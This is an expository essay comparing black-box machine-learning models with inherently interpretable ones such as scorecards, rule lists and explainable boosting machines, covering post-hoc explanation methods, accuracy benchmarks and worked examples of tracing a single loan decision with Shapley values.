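# Black-box and inherently interpretable models compared on traceability, debugging, trust and bias detection

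## What separates a black-box model from an inherently interpretable one?

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default, that police will arrest a released prisoner again, or that a knee x-ray shows severe arthritis. Some of these models are small. Criminologists used point systems to score parole candidates in the 1920s, and doctors still use hundreds of point systems that fit on a card. Machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to past cases, produced much larger models. A random forest averages the answers of hundreds of decision trees. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of a long series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, often with millions of weights. Nobody can follow a computation of that size by eye. For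 about a decade, researchers have disagreed over how much this matters and whether courts, banks and hospitals should prefer models that a person can read.

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "black box", which has two meanings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguished models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from proprietary models, whose formulas outsiders never see. Below, "black-box model" means only the first kind, and "undisclosed model" means any model whose owner keeps its workings secret.

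Whether a model is public does not determine whether people can understand it. If a bank keeps a five-line scorecard secret, the model is undisclosed, but any clerk could read it. The best-known real case is probably COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its owner treats the formula as a trade secret, but experts designed it by hand from surveys, and Rudin concluded from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. A neural network with published weights is the opposite case. Anyone can download it, run it and draw its full structure as a diagram, but as Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, the individual neurons in the diagram may mean nothing to the person looking at it.

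Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not make it any simpler. Outsiders can see which inputs a published black-box model uses and test it on any case, but they may not be able to query an undisclosed scorecard at all. Rudin adds that secrecy can lead to complexity, because competitors could reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs, which gives the owner a reason to make it longer.

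### Models that a person can read

An inherently interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that a person can read how its inputs produce its output. Which restriction helps depends on the field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem. The algorithm searches a family of models f for the one that minimises

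average error of f on the training data + C × interpretability penalty of f

and it may also have to respect hard limits, such as a ban on more than ten rules. For a decision tree the penalty can be the number of end points. If C is 0.01, the algorithm adds another end point only when doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

The simplest family of interpretable models is the points-based scorecard. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea, a breathing disorder. An age of 60 or more adds 4 points, high blood pressure adds 4, a body mass index of at least 30 adds 2, an index of at least 40 adds a further 2, and being female subtracts 6. Patients who score above 1 get a diagnostic test. A 50-year-old woman with high blood pressure and an index of 32 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 and does not get the test. A man of the same age with the same readings scores 6 and gets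 it, and anyone with the scorecard can see that sex alone made the difference. Other scorecards include a table that converts each total into a probability.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, which the user tries in order until one fits. Rudin's example is a complete model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, the model predicts an arrest within two years. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, it predicts an arrest. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, it predicts an arrest. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

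A decision tree also uses a sequence of questions, but the next question can depend on the previous answer. A made-up medical rule in Rudin and colleagues works well as a small tree. The first question is whether the patient has high blood pressure. If not, the result is no. If so, the next question is the patient's sex. For a woman, the last question is about heart failure. For a man, the next question is whether he has had a stroke and, if he has not, the last is whether he is over 70. The tree has six end points, and reaching one takes at most four questions.

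Scorecards belong to a larger class, the generalized additive models (GAMs). Where a scorecard gives a fixed number of points for a condition, a GAM gives each input a whole curve, so that the contribution of age or blood sugar can rise, level off and fall again. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced in *InterpretML*, is a modern GAM with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

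g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, which can be shown as a heat map. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where the contributions can be added; for a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually the logarithm of the odds. To make a prediction, the computer looks up the height of each curve and surface at the patient's values, adds the heights to the baseline, and converts the total back into a probability. For example, if the baseline for diabetes is −2.0 and a patient's blood sugar contributes +1.1, her age +0.4, her weight +0.3, and the pairing of age and weight −0.1, the total is −0.3, or a probability of about 43 percent. The four contributions account for the entire difference between the baseline and the total.

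An EBM is more flexible than older GAMs because of how it learns the curves. The algorithm builds them from many shallow trees, training on one input at a time in rotation, in steps so small that the order of the inputs does not matter. It then selects the pairs of inputs that need their own term. The result is a set of plots that a reader can understand without knowing about the trees.

Images and sound need a different approach because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a neural network that first predicts named concepts from the raw input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. For example, a CBM can predict concepts such as bone spurs from a knee x-ray, then use them to grade the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only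 a flaw in the image can correct that one value, which changes the grade.

### Explanations added afterwards

Instead of using a readable model, developers can keep the black box and use a separate method after training to explain its behaviour. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The two dominant methods both explain one prediction at a time.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of the case at hand, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the black-box model on each one. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence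 of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a weakness: a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the original case, that no linear model can approximate it accurately.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model's average estimate of default is 20 percent, and its estimate for one applicant is 80 percent. Knowing only her debt would put the estimate at 50 percent, and knowing only her income would put it at 30 percent. If debt comes first, it adds 30 points and income adds the other 30. If income comes first, it adds 10 points and debt adds 50. SHAP averages over the possible orders and credits debt with 40 points and income with 20, which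 together make up the 60-point gap. With many inputs, there are too many combinations to calculate, so the software has to approximate, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently.

Both methods add a second, simpler explanation to the original model. Rudin holds that such explanations cannot be faithful everywhere, where faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The issue hardly arises for a simple model because, as Lundberg and Lee put it, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

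### How readable is readable?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate step has a meaning that someone can state. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they generally cannot prove this for deep neural networks.

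Any type of model can be too large for a person to simulate. A linear model with 5,000 inputs only multiplies and adds, but Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect any user to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute, even if every weight is visible. A balanced decision tree with 4,096 end points reaches each prediction in twelve questions, so a nurse could follow the decision for any single patient. But the whole tree contains 4,095 questions, too many for anyone to look over and say how it treats diabetics or whether it ever does something absurd. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the length of a single computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its trees to keep them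 simulatable.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. That seems right if the test is whether a person can simulate the model, but it matters less to someone who needs only the reasons for one decision. Rudin describes a credit model that could contain hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, yet a rejected applicant would need to see only one rule that applied to her.

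No one has set a limit for "reasonable time". *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability. Its own survey counted how many multiple-choice questions people answered correctly about a formula's output. This kind of test at least gives a numerical measure of readability, though the result will depend on who the readers are.

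EBMs do better on decomposability than on simulation. Each curve is easy to read, but few people could keep thirty curves and a dozen heat maps in mind together. People can also read a part correctly and still misunderstand it. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Anyone who takes that weight for the effect of the vaccine may get the sign wrong. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) reports a related problem with using EBMs to control wind farms. The explanations from an accurate and transparent EBM were not necessarily ones that an expert could justify. The paper proposes that experts prune or extend the model after training, though this may reduce its accuracy.

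Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is a claim somebody has to verify, and that explanations from such models should be tested for faithfulness just as post-hoc ones are. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism inside language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in record of which words mattered to the output, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found that papers on the question had reached contradictory conclusions.

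The warning applies to some model families more than others. It hardly applies to a scorecard, because the card is the whole computation and there is no hidden step for a reading to misrepresent. It applies more to a CBM, because a neural network still produces the concepts and only the second stage is open to view. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to the hidden first stage and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A unit labelled "bone spur" can be responding to something else. Post-hoc methods are therefore useful on interpretable models too, and Madsen and colleagues suggest that agreement between the two kinds of explanation can help to validate both.

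### The usual case, and a fair comparison

Rudin and colleagues make a practical case for interpretable models. They argue that black-box models often give the right answer for the wrong reason, so they do well on test data and then fail in use. Users cannot easily tell when conditions have changed, and bias by race or sex is much harder to establish than in a readable model. Rudin and colleagues also expect people to combine a readable model more sensibly with their own knowledge. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could see the formula would know to allow for it. In *What is AI interpretability?*, written for IBM, McGrath and Jonker repeat much of this case, listing trust, fairness, debugging and regulatory compliance among the benefits, but they assume that simpler models tend to be less accurate, which Rudin denies.

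The academic case for interpretable models is more careful about trust than the corporate one. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model may just as well produce distrust, because it lets users decide whether to trust it. They also think interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can easily check the result.

Much of the evidence in the case against black-box models mixes the effects of opaque models with those of secrecy and long forms. COMPAS, the standard example, is by Rudin's own account probably an interpretable model that is kept secret. A judge who does not know that it omits the current charge has not been given that information, and she could learn it from a one-page data sheet. COMPAS can also require more than 130 entries, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them independently, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake.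 This is a good argument for short forms, but it applies equally to a published scorecard with 130 lines and hardly at all to a neural network with five inputs.

A fair comparison therefore needs three arrangements: a black-box model alone, the same model with post-hoc explanations, and an interpretable model. In all three, the owner must disclose the model to the same people, keep the same records of data, versions and decisions, and run the same tests before and after release. Any advantage the interpretable model still has under these conditions comes from its form, while any that disappears came from disclosure, record-keeping or testing, which the owner of a black box could also have provided. The comparison has to include the black box without explanations because otherwise nobody can tell whether a post-hoc explanation helped or merely accompanied a good model.

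Each of the four practical criteria allows a measurement:

- Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, computation, model version and data behind it; a test gives reviewers a stored decision and checks whether they can reproduce it and say which changes would reverse it.
- For debugging, experimenters plant known faults in the data or the model and count how many people find and repair, and how quickly.
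- Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, and experimenters can count both.
- For bias, they build in a known dependence on a protected trait or on a proxy (an input that carries information about the trait), and compare how often readers of the model notice it with how often an outcome test does, that is, a comparison of decisions or error rates across groups that requires no reading.

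A good result on one of these cannot substitute for a good result on another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

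## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. It seems natural to expect a trade-off, because developers who restrict a model's form rule out some of the patterns it could otherwise have learned. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that showed learning methods losing accuracy as they became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart did not come from any data and that neither axis has a scale.

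Her claim is narrower than that word suggests, because it covers only structured data with meaningful inputs, meaning tables whose columns hold things like age, income or the number of earlier arrests. It does not cover images and text, where neural networks are far more accurate. On such tables, once analysts have prepared the data well, she often sees no significant difference in accuracy between complex models (neural networks, boosted trees or random forests) and simpler ones (logistic regression or rule lists). She argues that nobody should assume a gap in advance, not that the gap is zero on every dataset. A few good examples can support that claim, but a bank cannot use them to work out how much accuracy it would lose on its own data.

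### The evidence behind the claim

Rudin came to this view while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. When the team ran different algorithms on a fixed version of the data, their performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance more by examining what a model had learned, fixing any errors they noticed in the data or in their assumptions about how the data arose, and fitting the model again. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, with a few meaningful inputs that the team had constructed. Rudin gives no figure for the gain from these fixes, so the claim that they helped more than switching algorithms rests on her description of the project.

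Her second example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), an undisclosed score that courts use in bail and parole decisions. People have long disputed whether it is racially biased. Rudin compares it with the short rule list that the CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) algorithm found for Broward County. On the Broward data, the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

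This result counts against COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. COMPAS is probably an interpretable model itself, so its tie with a rule list doesn't show how either would compare with boosted trees. Two studies that Rudin cites are more relevant, Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013) and Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017). She says they show that standard machine learning and interpretable methods predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

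In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black-box model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

### Why a simple and accurate model might exist

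Most of these cases come from Rudin's own projects, and a sceptic could say that she has been lucky with her data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a general reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Their starting point is an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set collects all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

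{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + e}

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and e is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If f* is wrong on 20 percent of cases and e is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 25 percent of cases.

The argument is that a finite dataset cannot single out one correct model, so the Rashomon set, the models nearly as accurate as the best one, may be very large. A large and varied set is likely to include at least one model simple enough to read. Semenova and colleagues quantify this with an idealised case in which a complex family contains 100,000 models, 1 percent of them in the Rashomon set, and a simple family consists of 526 models drawn at random from the complex one. The chance that all 526 fall outside the set is about 0.99 to the power 526, or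 half a percent, so an analyst who searched only the simple family would almost certainly find a good model.

Real scorecards and rule lists are not random draws, as the paper acknowledges, which matters because the Rashomon sets that Semenova and colleagues measured were tiny compared with the families around them. Among decision trees up to seven questions deep, even a "large" Rashomon set made up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the family. A simple family drawn at random would need more than 10³⁹ members to have a good chance of including a model from that set. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore not enough on its own to show that it probably contains a simple model.

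The main theorem also requires that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. The set then contains at least as many simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of a certain radius that fit inside it.

The first condition fails, for example, if a machine breaks down exactly when one of two valves is open and the other is shut, and all four combinations are equally common. A scorecard that gives points to each valve separately can get at most three of the four combinations right. A tree that checks one valve and then the other gets all four right, and so do countless larger trees with unnecessary checks added. The Rashomon set is therefore large, but no scorecard comes close to the accuracy of the models in it. The accuracy lost also depends on which interpretable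 family the developer picks, since the small tree is easy to read and loses no accuracy.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, so they also compared five common algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public classification datasets. They estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data. Wherever the set was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. Where it was small, the algorithms performed very differently on some datasets. They suggest running several standard algorithms first, because if all perform about equally well, searching for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

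The main experiments also used a generous tolerance of 5 percentage points. Over 100,000 decisions, that difference in error rate means 5,000 more mistakes, and few hospitals would consider two such models equally accurate. The theory gives a reason to look for a good simple model, but only a direct comparison can show how accurate it is.

### Additive models against boosted trees

*TabArena*, a recent benchmark, tests EBMs and black-box models under the same conditions. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that they judged to be real prediction tasks on sound data. They ran 16 kinds of model, trying the default settings and, for most models, 200 random ones. They also combined the predictions from several settings into an ensemble. The EBM's developers chose its range of settings, so Rudin's objection that researchers tend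 to tune their own method carefully and neglect the simple ones they compare it with has little force here. A few of the EBM's runs exceeded the one-hour time limit, which worked in its favour.

The main measure is an Elo rating, as in chess, with each dataset counting as a match between two models. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 91 percent of datasets, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. With tuning and ensembling, the EBM reached 1,292. Two leading packages for boosted trees, CatBoost and LightGBM, reached 1,489 and 1,532, and the best model overall, a neural network called RealMLP, reached 1,569. These ratings imply that the EBM would beat CatBoost on about one dataset in four and LightGBM on about one in five. It would beat a tuned random forest, which is also a black box, on about 63 percent of datasets.

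Much of the gap appears only after tuning and ensembling, which added 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM. At default settings, the EBM scored 1,202, almost level with LightGBM at 1,206 and close to XGBoost, another boosted-tree package, at 1,229, though CatBoost already scored 1,432. The ensembled EBM is also harder to read than a single one because it blends several models, each with its own set of curves.

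Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. Erickson and colleagues also calculate that, averaged over the datasets, the best model's error was 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's, 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's and 7.6 percent lower than CatBoost's. These percentages are relative, so an error of 0.20 reduced by 14.4 percent would be about 0.17.

### What the averages hide

Defenders of black-box models reply that even a modest average gap can hide datasets on which the loss is severe, and the individual results support them. The table shows six of the 51 tasks, with every model tuned and ensembled. The first four tasks use AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better. The last two use root mean squared error, the typical size of the error, so lower is better. The last column shows TabPFN, a newer kind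 of black-box model described below.

| Task | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | not run |
| Customer churn (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.924 |
| German credit (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| Airline satisfaction (AUC) | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | not run |
| Concrete strength (error) | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
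| Airfoil noise (error) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On credit card default and customer churn, the EBM performs as well as the black boxes, while the plain linear model is far behind. On German credit, the difference of 0.008 is smaller than the variation between test splits, which is about 0.02. On the airline data, the EBM and CatBoost both score near the maximum, so a similarly small difference in score is a large relative difference in errors. Out of 100,000 random pairs of one satisfied and one dissatisfied passenger, the EBM would put about 1,400 in the wrong order and CatBoost about 500.

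The EBM loses accuracy most clearly on the airfoil data, which record the noise of a wing section in a wind tunnel. Its typical error there is 45 percent higher than CatBoost's and 80 percent higher than TabPFN's, probably because the noise depends on three or more inputs acting together, and an EBM has no terms that combine more than two. The EBM also predicts diamond prices less accurately than CatBoost, with an error of 612 compared with 521.

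Interpretable models may give up less accuracy when the outcome depends heavily on things the data doesn't record. Whether a person repays a loan depends on a lot that no column records, such as a future illness or divorce, so all good models soon reach the same limit on accuracy. The wind-tunnel table records almost all the physical conditions that determine noise, so a flexible model has more patterns to find. Concrete fits less well, since its strength is also determined by physics but the EBM's error is only about 4 percent higher than CatBoost's. If the pattern holds in general, it supports Rudin's argument, because the decisions that worry her most, about bail, parole and credit, mostly involve outcomes that are hard to predict.

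### Tabular foundation models

Since Rudin wrote, the competition has changed. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. It takes a new training table as input, together with the cases to predict, and produces answers without any further fitting. The version that Erickson and colleagues tested could handle only 10,000 training rows, but on the 33 datasets small enough for it, it won by a large margin. (Two of the benchmark's authors also helped to develop it.)

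Newer results are similar. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan default datasets, and also did better on 6 of 7 datasets about how much lenders lose when a borrower defaults. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). *OmniTabBench* (2026) tested TabPFN, boosted trees and other neural networks on 1,815 datasets.

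These comparisons are all between black boxes, and adding up gaps measured on different datasets can't give the accuracy gap between an EBM and TabPFN-3. Still, credit default was the field where Rudin's case looked strongest. If a new kind of black box now consistently beats boosted trees there, an old tie between boosted trees and additive models is no longer enough to show that interpretable models match the best black boxes.

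### An additive model for insurance

Additive models have improved too. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes one in which a small neural network learns the curve for each input and a larger one learns the surface for each selected pair. These curves and surfaces can be plotted, as in an EBM. Training drops inputs that contribute little, smooths the curves, and can force a curve to rise steadily. Insurers need this last feature because a worse claims record should never lower a driver's predicted risk.

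The interpretable model was tested on 163,212 Belgian motor policies, predicting the number of claims on each. The final version used seven single inputs and five pairs of inputs. Its error on the test data, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual number of claims, was 0.3788. The error was 0.3795 for an unrestricted neural network, 0.3798 for boosted trees, 0.3801 for an EBM and 0.3803 for the industry's traditional linear model.

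The interpretable model came first by about 0.2 percent, but this was on one dataset and one test split, in a comparison run by its own designers, so it would be safer to call the result a tie. The score of an older additive model, built from smooth curves called splines, is more informative. It came last with 0.3840, and the gap between the two additive models is more than seven times the gap between the better one and the best black box. Rudin similarly notes that tuning a single algorithm can change its performance more than switching to another algorithm does.

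Laub and colleagues also tested their model on artificial data, where it did much better than an ordinary neural network. This result counts for less because they generated the data from a formula that adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, which is exactly the structure an additive model assumes. They suggest that this also helped the older additive models.

### What one percentage point means

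Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year. A black-box model gets 20 percent of them wrong and an EBM gets 21 percent wrong, so choosing the EBM means 1,000 more mistakes. Their cost depends on the type of mistake, which the error rate alone doesn't show. The lender loses $300,000 if all 1,000 are good customers it turns away, at $300 in lost profit each, and $5 million if all are loans that default, at $5,000 each.

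Switching models would affect more than 1,000 people. The two models might disagree on 5,000 applications, with the black box correct on 3,000 and the EBM correct on 2,000. Switching would then change the answer for all 5,000 people, while the net difference in correct answers would be 1,000.

The lender also needs enough data to know that the gap is real. With this level of disagreement and a test set of 1,000 cases, the margin of error on the measured difference would be about plus or minus 1.4 points, so a true gap of one point could easily disappear or appear to favour the wrong model. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points. Trying both models takes little computing time. In the tests by Erickson and colleagues, an EBM with default settings typically trained in less than five seconds per 1,000 rows.

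### The case for repairing the data

Rudin objects that all such benchmarks compare models on a fixed dataset. In a real project, analysts look at what the model has learned, fix mistakes they find in the data and train again. If an interpretable model helps them find more mistakes, it may end up more accurate than a black box that would have beaten it on the original data. The lender's one-point gap would close if 2 percent of its records had a fault visible only in the EBM's curves and fixing it corrected the decisions on half of those records.

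The benchmark does not test this possibility, because Erickson and colleagues allowed no reworking of the inputs, which they say could change the ranking of the models. They also removed datasets with quality problems and those in which conditions change over time. This makes the comparison between algorithms fair, but it excludes data like the New York grid records, where a readable model would be most useful.

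Rudin's answer leaves a gap, because analysts can also train a black-box model on the repaired data. A lender could use an EBM to find the faults, fix them, and then deploy CatBoost. The repair argument is therefore a strong reason to build an interpretable model during development, but a weaker reason to deploy it. In New York the sparse models were still the most accurate after the repairs, so accuracy gave no reason to switch to a black box. To find out how often interpretable models remain the most accurate, researchers would have to give the same raw records to two sets of teams, one working with readable models and the other with black boxes and post-hoc explanations, and score their final models on new cases.

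## Can a single decision be traced to its causes?

A model's accuracy over thousands of cases doesn't explain why a bank refused one applicant. If she asks why, she may want to know how the model computed her score, including which inputs moved it, in which direction and by how much. She may want to know the decision's provenance, including what data the bank held on her, which version of the model it ran, and which past loans the model learned from. Or she may want to know why people like her repay less often, if they do. Someone who can read the model can answer the first question, but the other two require information from outside it.

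### One application on a scorecard

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) built a small loan scorecard from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The card accepts any application that scores more than 210 points. His example applicant wants to borrow €1,500 over 26 months. The table shows her points on each line next to the maximum possible.

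| Input | Her value | Her points | Highest possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €1,500 | 43 | 52 | 9 |
| Duration | 26 months | 9 | 37 | 28 |
| Instalments | 4% of income | 36 | 39 | 3 |
| Employment | 5 years | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Property | Car | 38 | 48 | 10 |
| Past approvals | One | 33 | 37 | 4 |
| Total | | 201 | 255 | 54 |

She needs ten more points. A duration of between 6 and 12 months would earn 19 points instead of 9 and bring her to 211. Owning a home or other real estate would also bring her to 211. Asking for €3,500 would bring her to 210, one point short. Anyone with the card can work this out in a few minutes.

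The arithmetic is not in dispute, but which input counts as the main cause of the refusal still depends on whom the bank compares her with. Compared with the highest possible score, she lost the most points on duration, 28 of the 54 missing. Compared with the lowest possible score, 174, she gained the most on employment, 11 of her 27 extra points. The amount earned her more points than any other line, but every applicant gets at least 37 for it.

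John-Mathews also trained a small neural network that refused the same application, and showed the case to 400 French adults in four groups. One group got no explanation, another got the scorecard, a third got a bar chart of Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP computes) for the network, and a fourth got two statements about changes that would have reversed the network's decision. He asked two questions about how to change the amount and the duration to improve the chances of approval. The scorecard group got 1.36 of them right on average, the group with the two statements 1.05, the bar-chart group 0.55 and the group with no explanation 0.49. The bar-chart group did best on whether an input had counted for or against the applicant, at 1.52 against 1.36 for the scorecard group. People can apparently learn the direction of an effect from a chart of contributions, but not what to do about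 it. The scorecard group had the whole model on one page, so they could look up the effect of a change in the table.

### What a reader cannot learn from the card

The applicant may wonder why a loan of €3,500 earns nine points more than one of €1,500, while one of €4,500 earns six fewer. Nothing on the card explains this. The bank may have checked larger loans more carefully before granting them, or the pattern may be noise in a small dataset. Asking for €3,500 would raise her score without making her any more likely to repay.

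Tull and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's structure from the structure of what it models. A user can infer the real structure from the model's only if the designers built the model to match real causes, as they try to do with causal models. Rudin also notes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

The card also doesn't show problems in the data used to build it. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the original release of German Credit contained several coding errors. One field had its codes reversed, so fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers appeared to be German and the rest foreign workers. That field is not on this scorecard, and the errors do not show that any of its six lines is wrong. But a card with a line for foreign workers could give points to the wrong people, even if its arithmetic were clear.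 The dataset also contains a larger share of bad loans than the bank had, so default rates calculated from the card's scores would be too high without a correction.

Researchers who work on accountability tend to define traceability broadly enough to include such facts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to work out which files, settings and human decisions led a system to behave as it did. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, cites Singh, Cobbe and Norval's argument that investigators must follow data between components and organisations because inspecting the model alone is not enough. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out, for software engineering, that even a complete record shows how things are connected but leaves somebody to judge whether the decision was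 justified.

### Replaying a decision

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the bank has logged the applicant's inputs and kept the version of the model it used, it can replay her decision exactly, however complicated the model is. Training a neural network involves chance, but the finished weights are fixed numbers, so running the network again next year will give the same score apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The bank can also change one input, say the duration to 12 months, and rerun the model to see whether the decision flips.

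A readable model doesn't help if these records are missing. If the bank stored only "201 points, refused", nobody could recover the applicant's inputs, because many combinations add up to 201. If the bank has since revised the points and thrown away the old card, nobody could check the sum either. Replaying a decision depends on record-keeping, which takes about the same effort for either kind of model.

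Replaying a black-box model's decision does not explain how the inputs led to the output, so developers usually turn to post-hoc methods for that.

### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

SHAP, introduced earlier with a loan example, gives each input its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

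where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

On the loan scorecard the order makes no difference, because each line adds the same points whatever is on the others. It matters once inputs interact. Suppose a bank's model flags an application for a fraud check only if the applicant applied online (x₁ = 1) and also changed address in the past month (x₂ = 1). The model is then f = x₁ × x₂. With two inputs the formula becomes

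φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1. To calculate her Shapley values, the bank must choose what to substitute for an input that is not yet known. One option is a baseline of zero for both inputs. The output is then 0 until both are known, so φ₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. φ₂ is the same, so the two inputs share responsibility equally.

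Another option is to average the model's output over the bank's other applicants. Suppose 90 percent of them apply online, 10 percent have just moved, and the two are independent. The average output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when neither of her features is held fixed, 0.1 when only her online application is, and 0.9 when only her move is.

φ₁ = ½ (0.1 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.055

φ₂ = ½ (0.9 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.1) = 0.855

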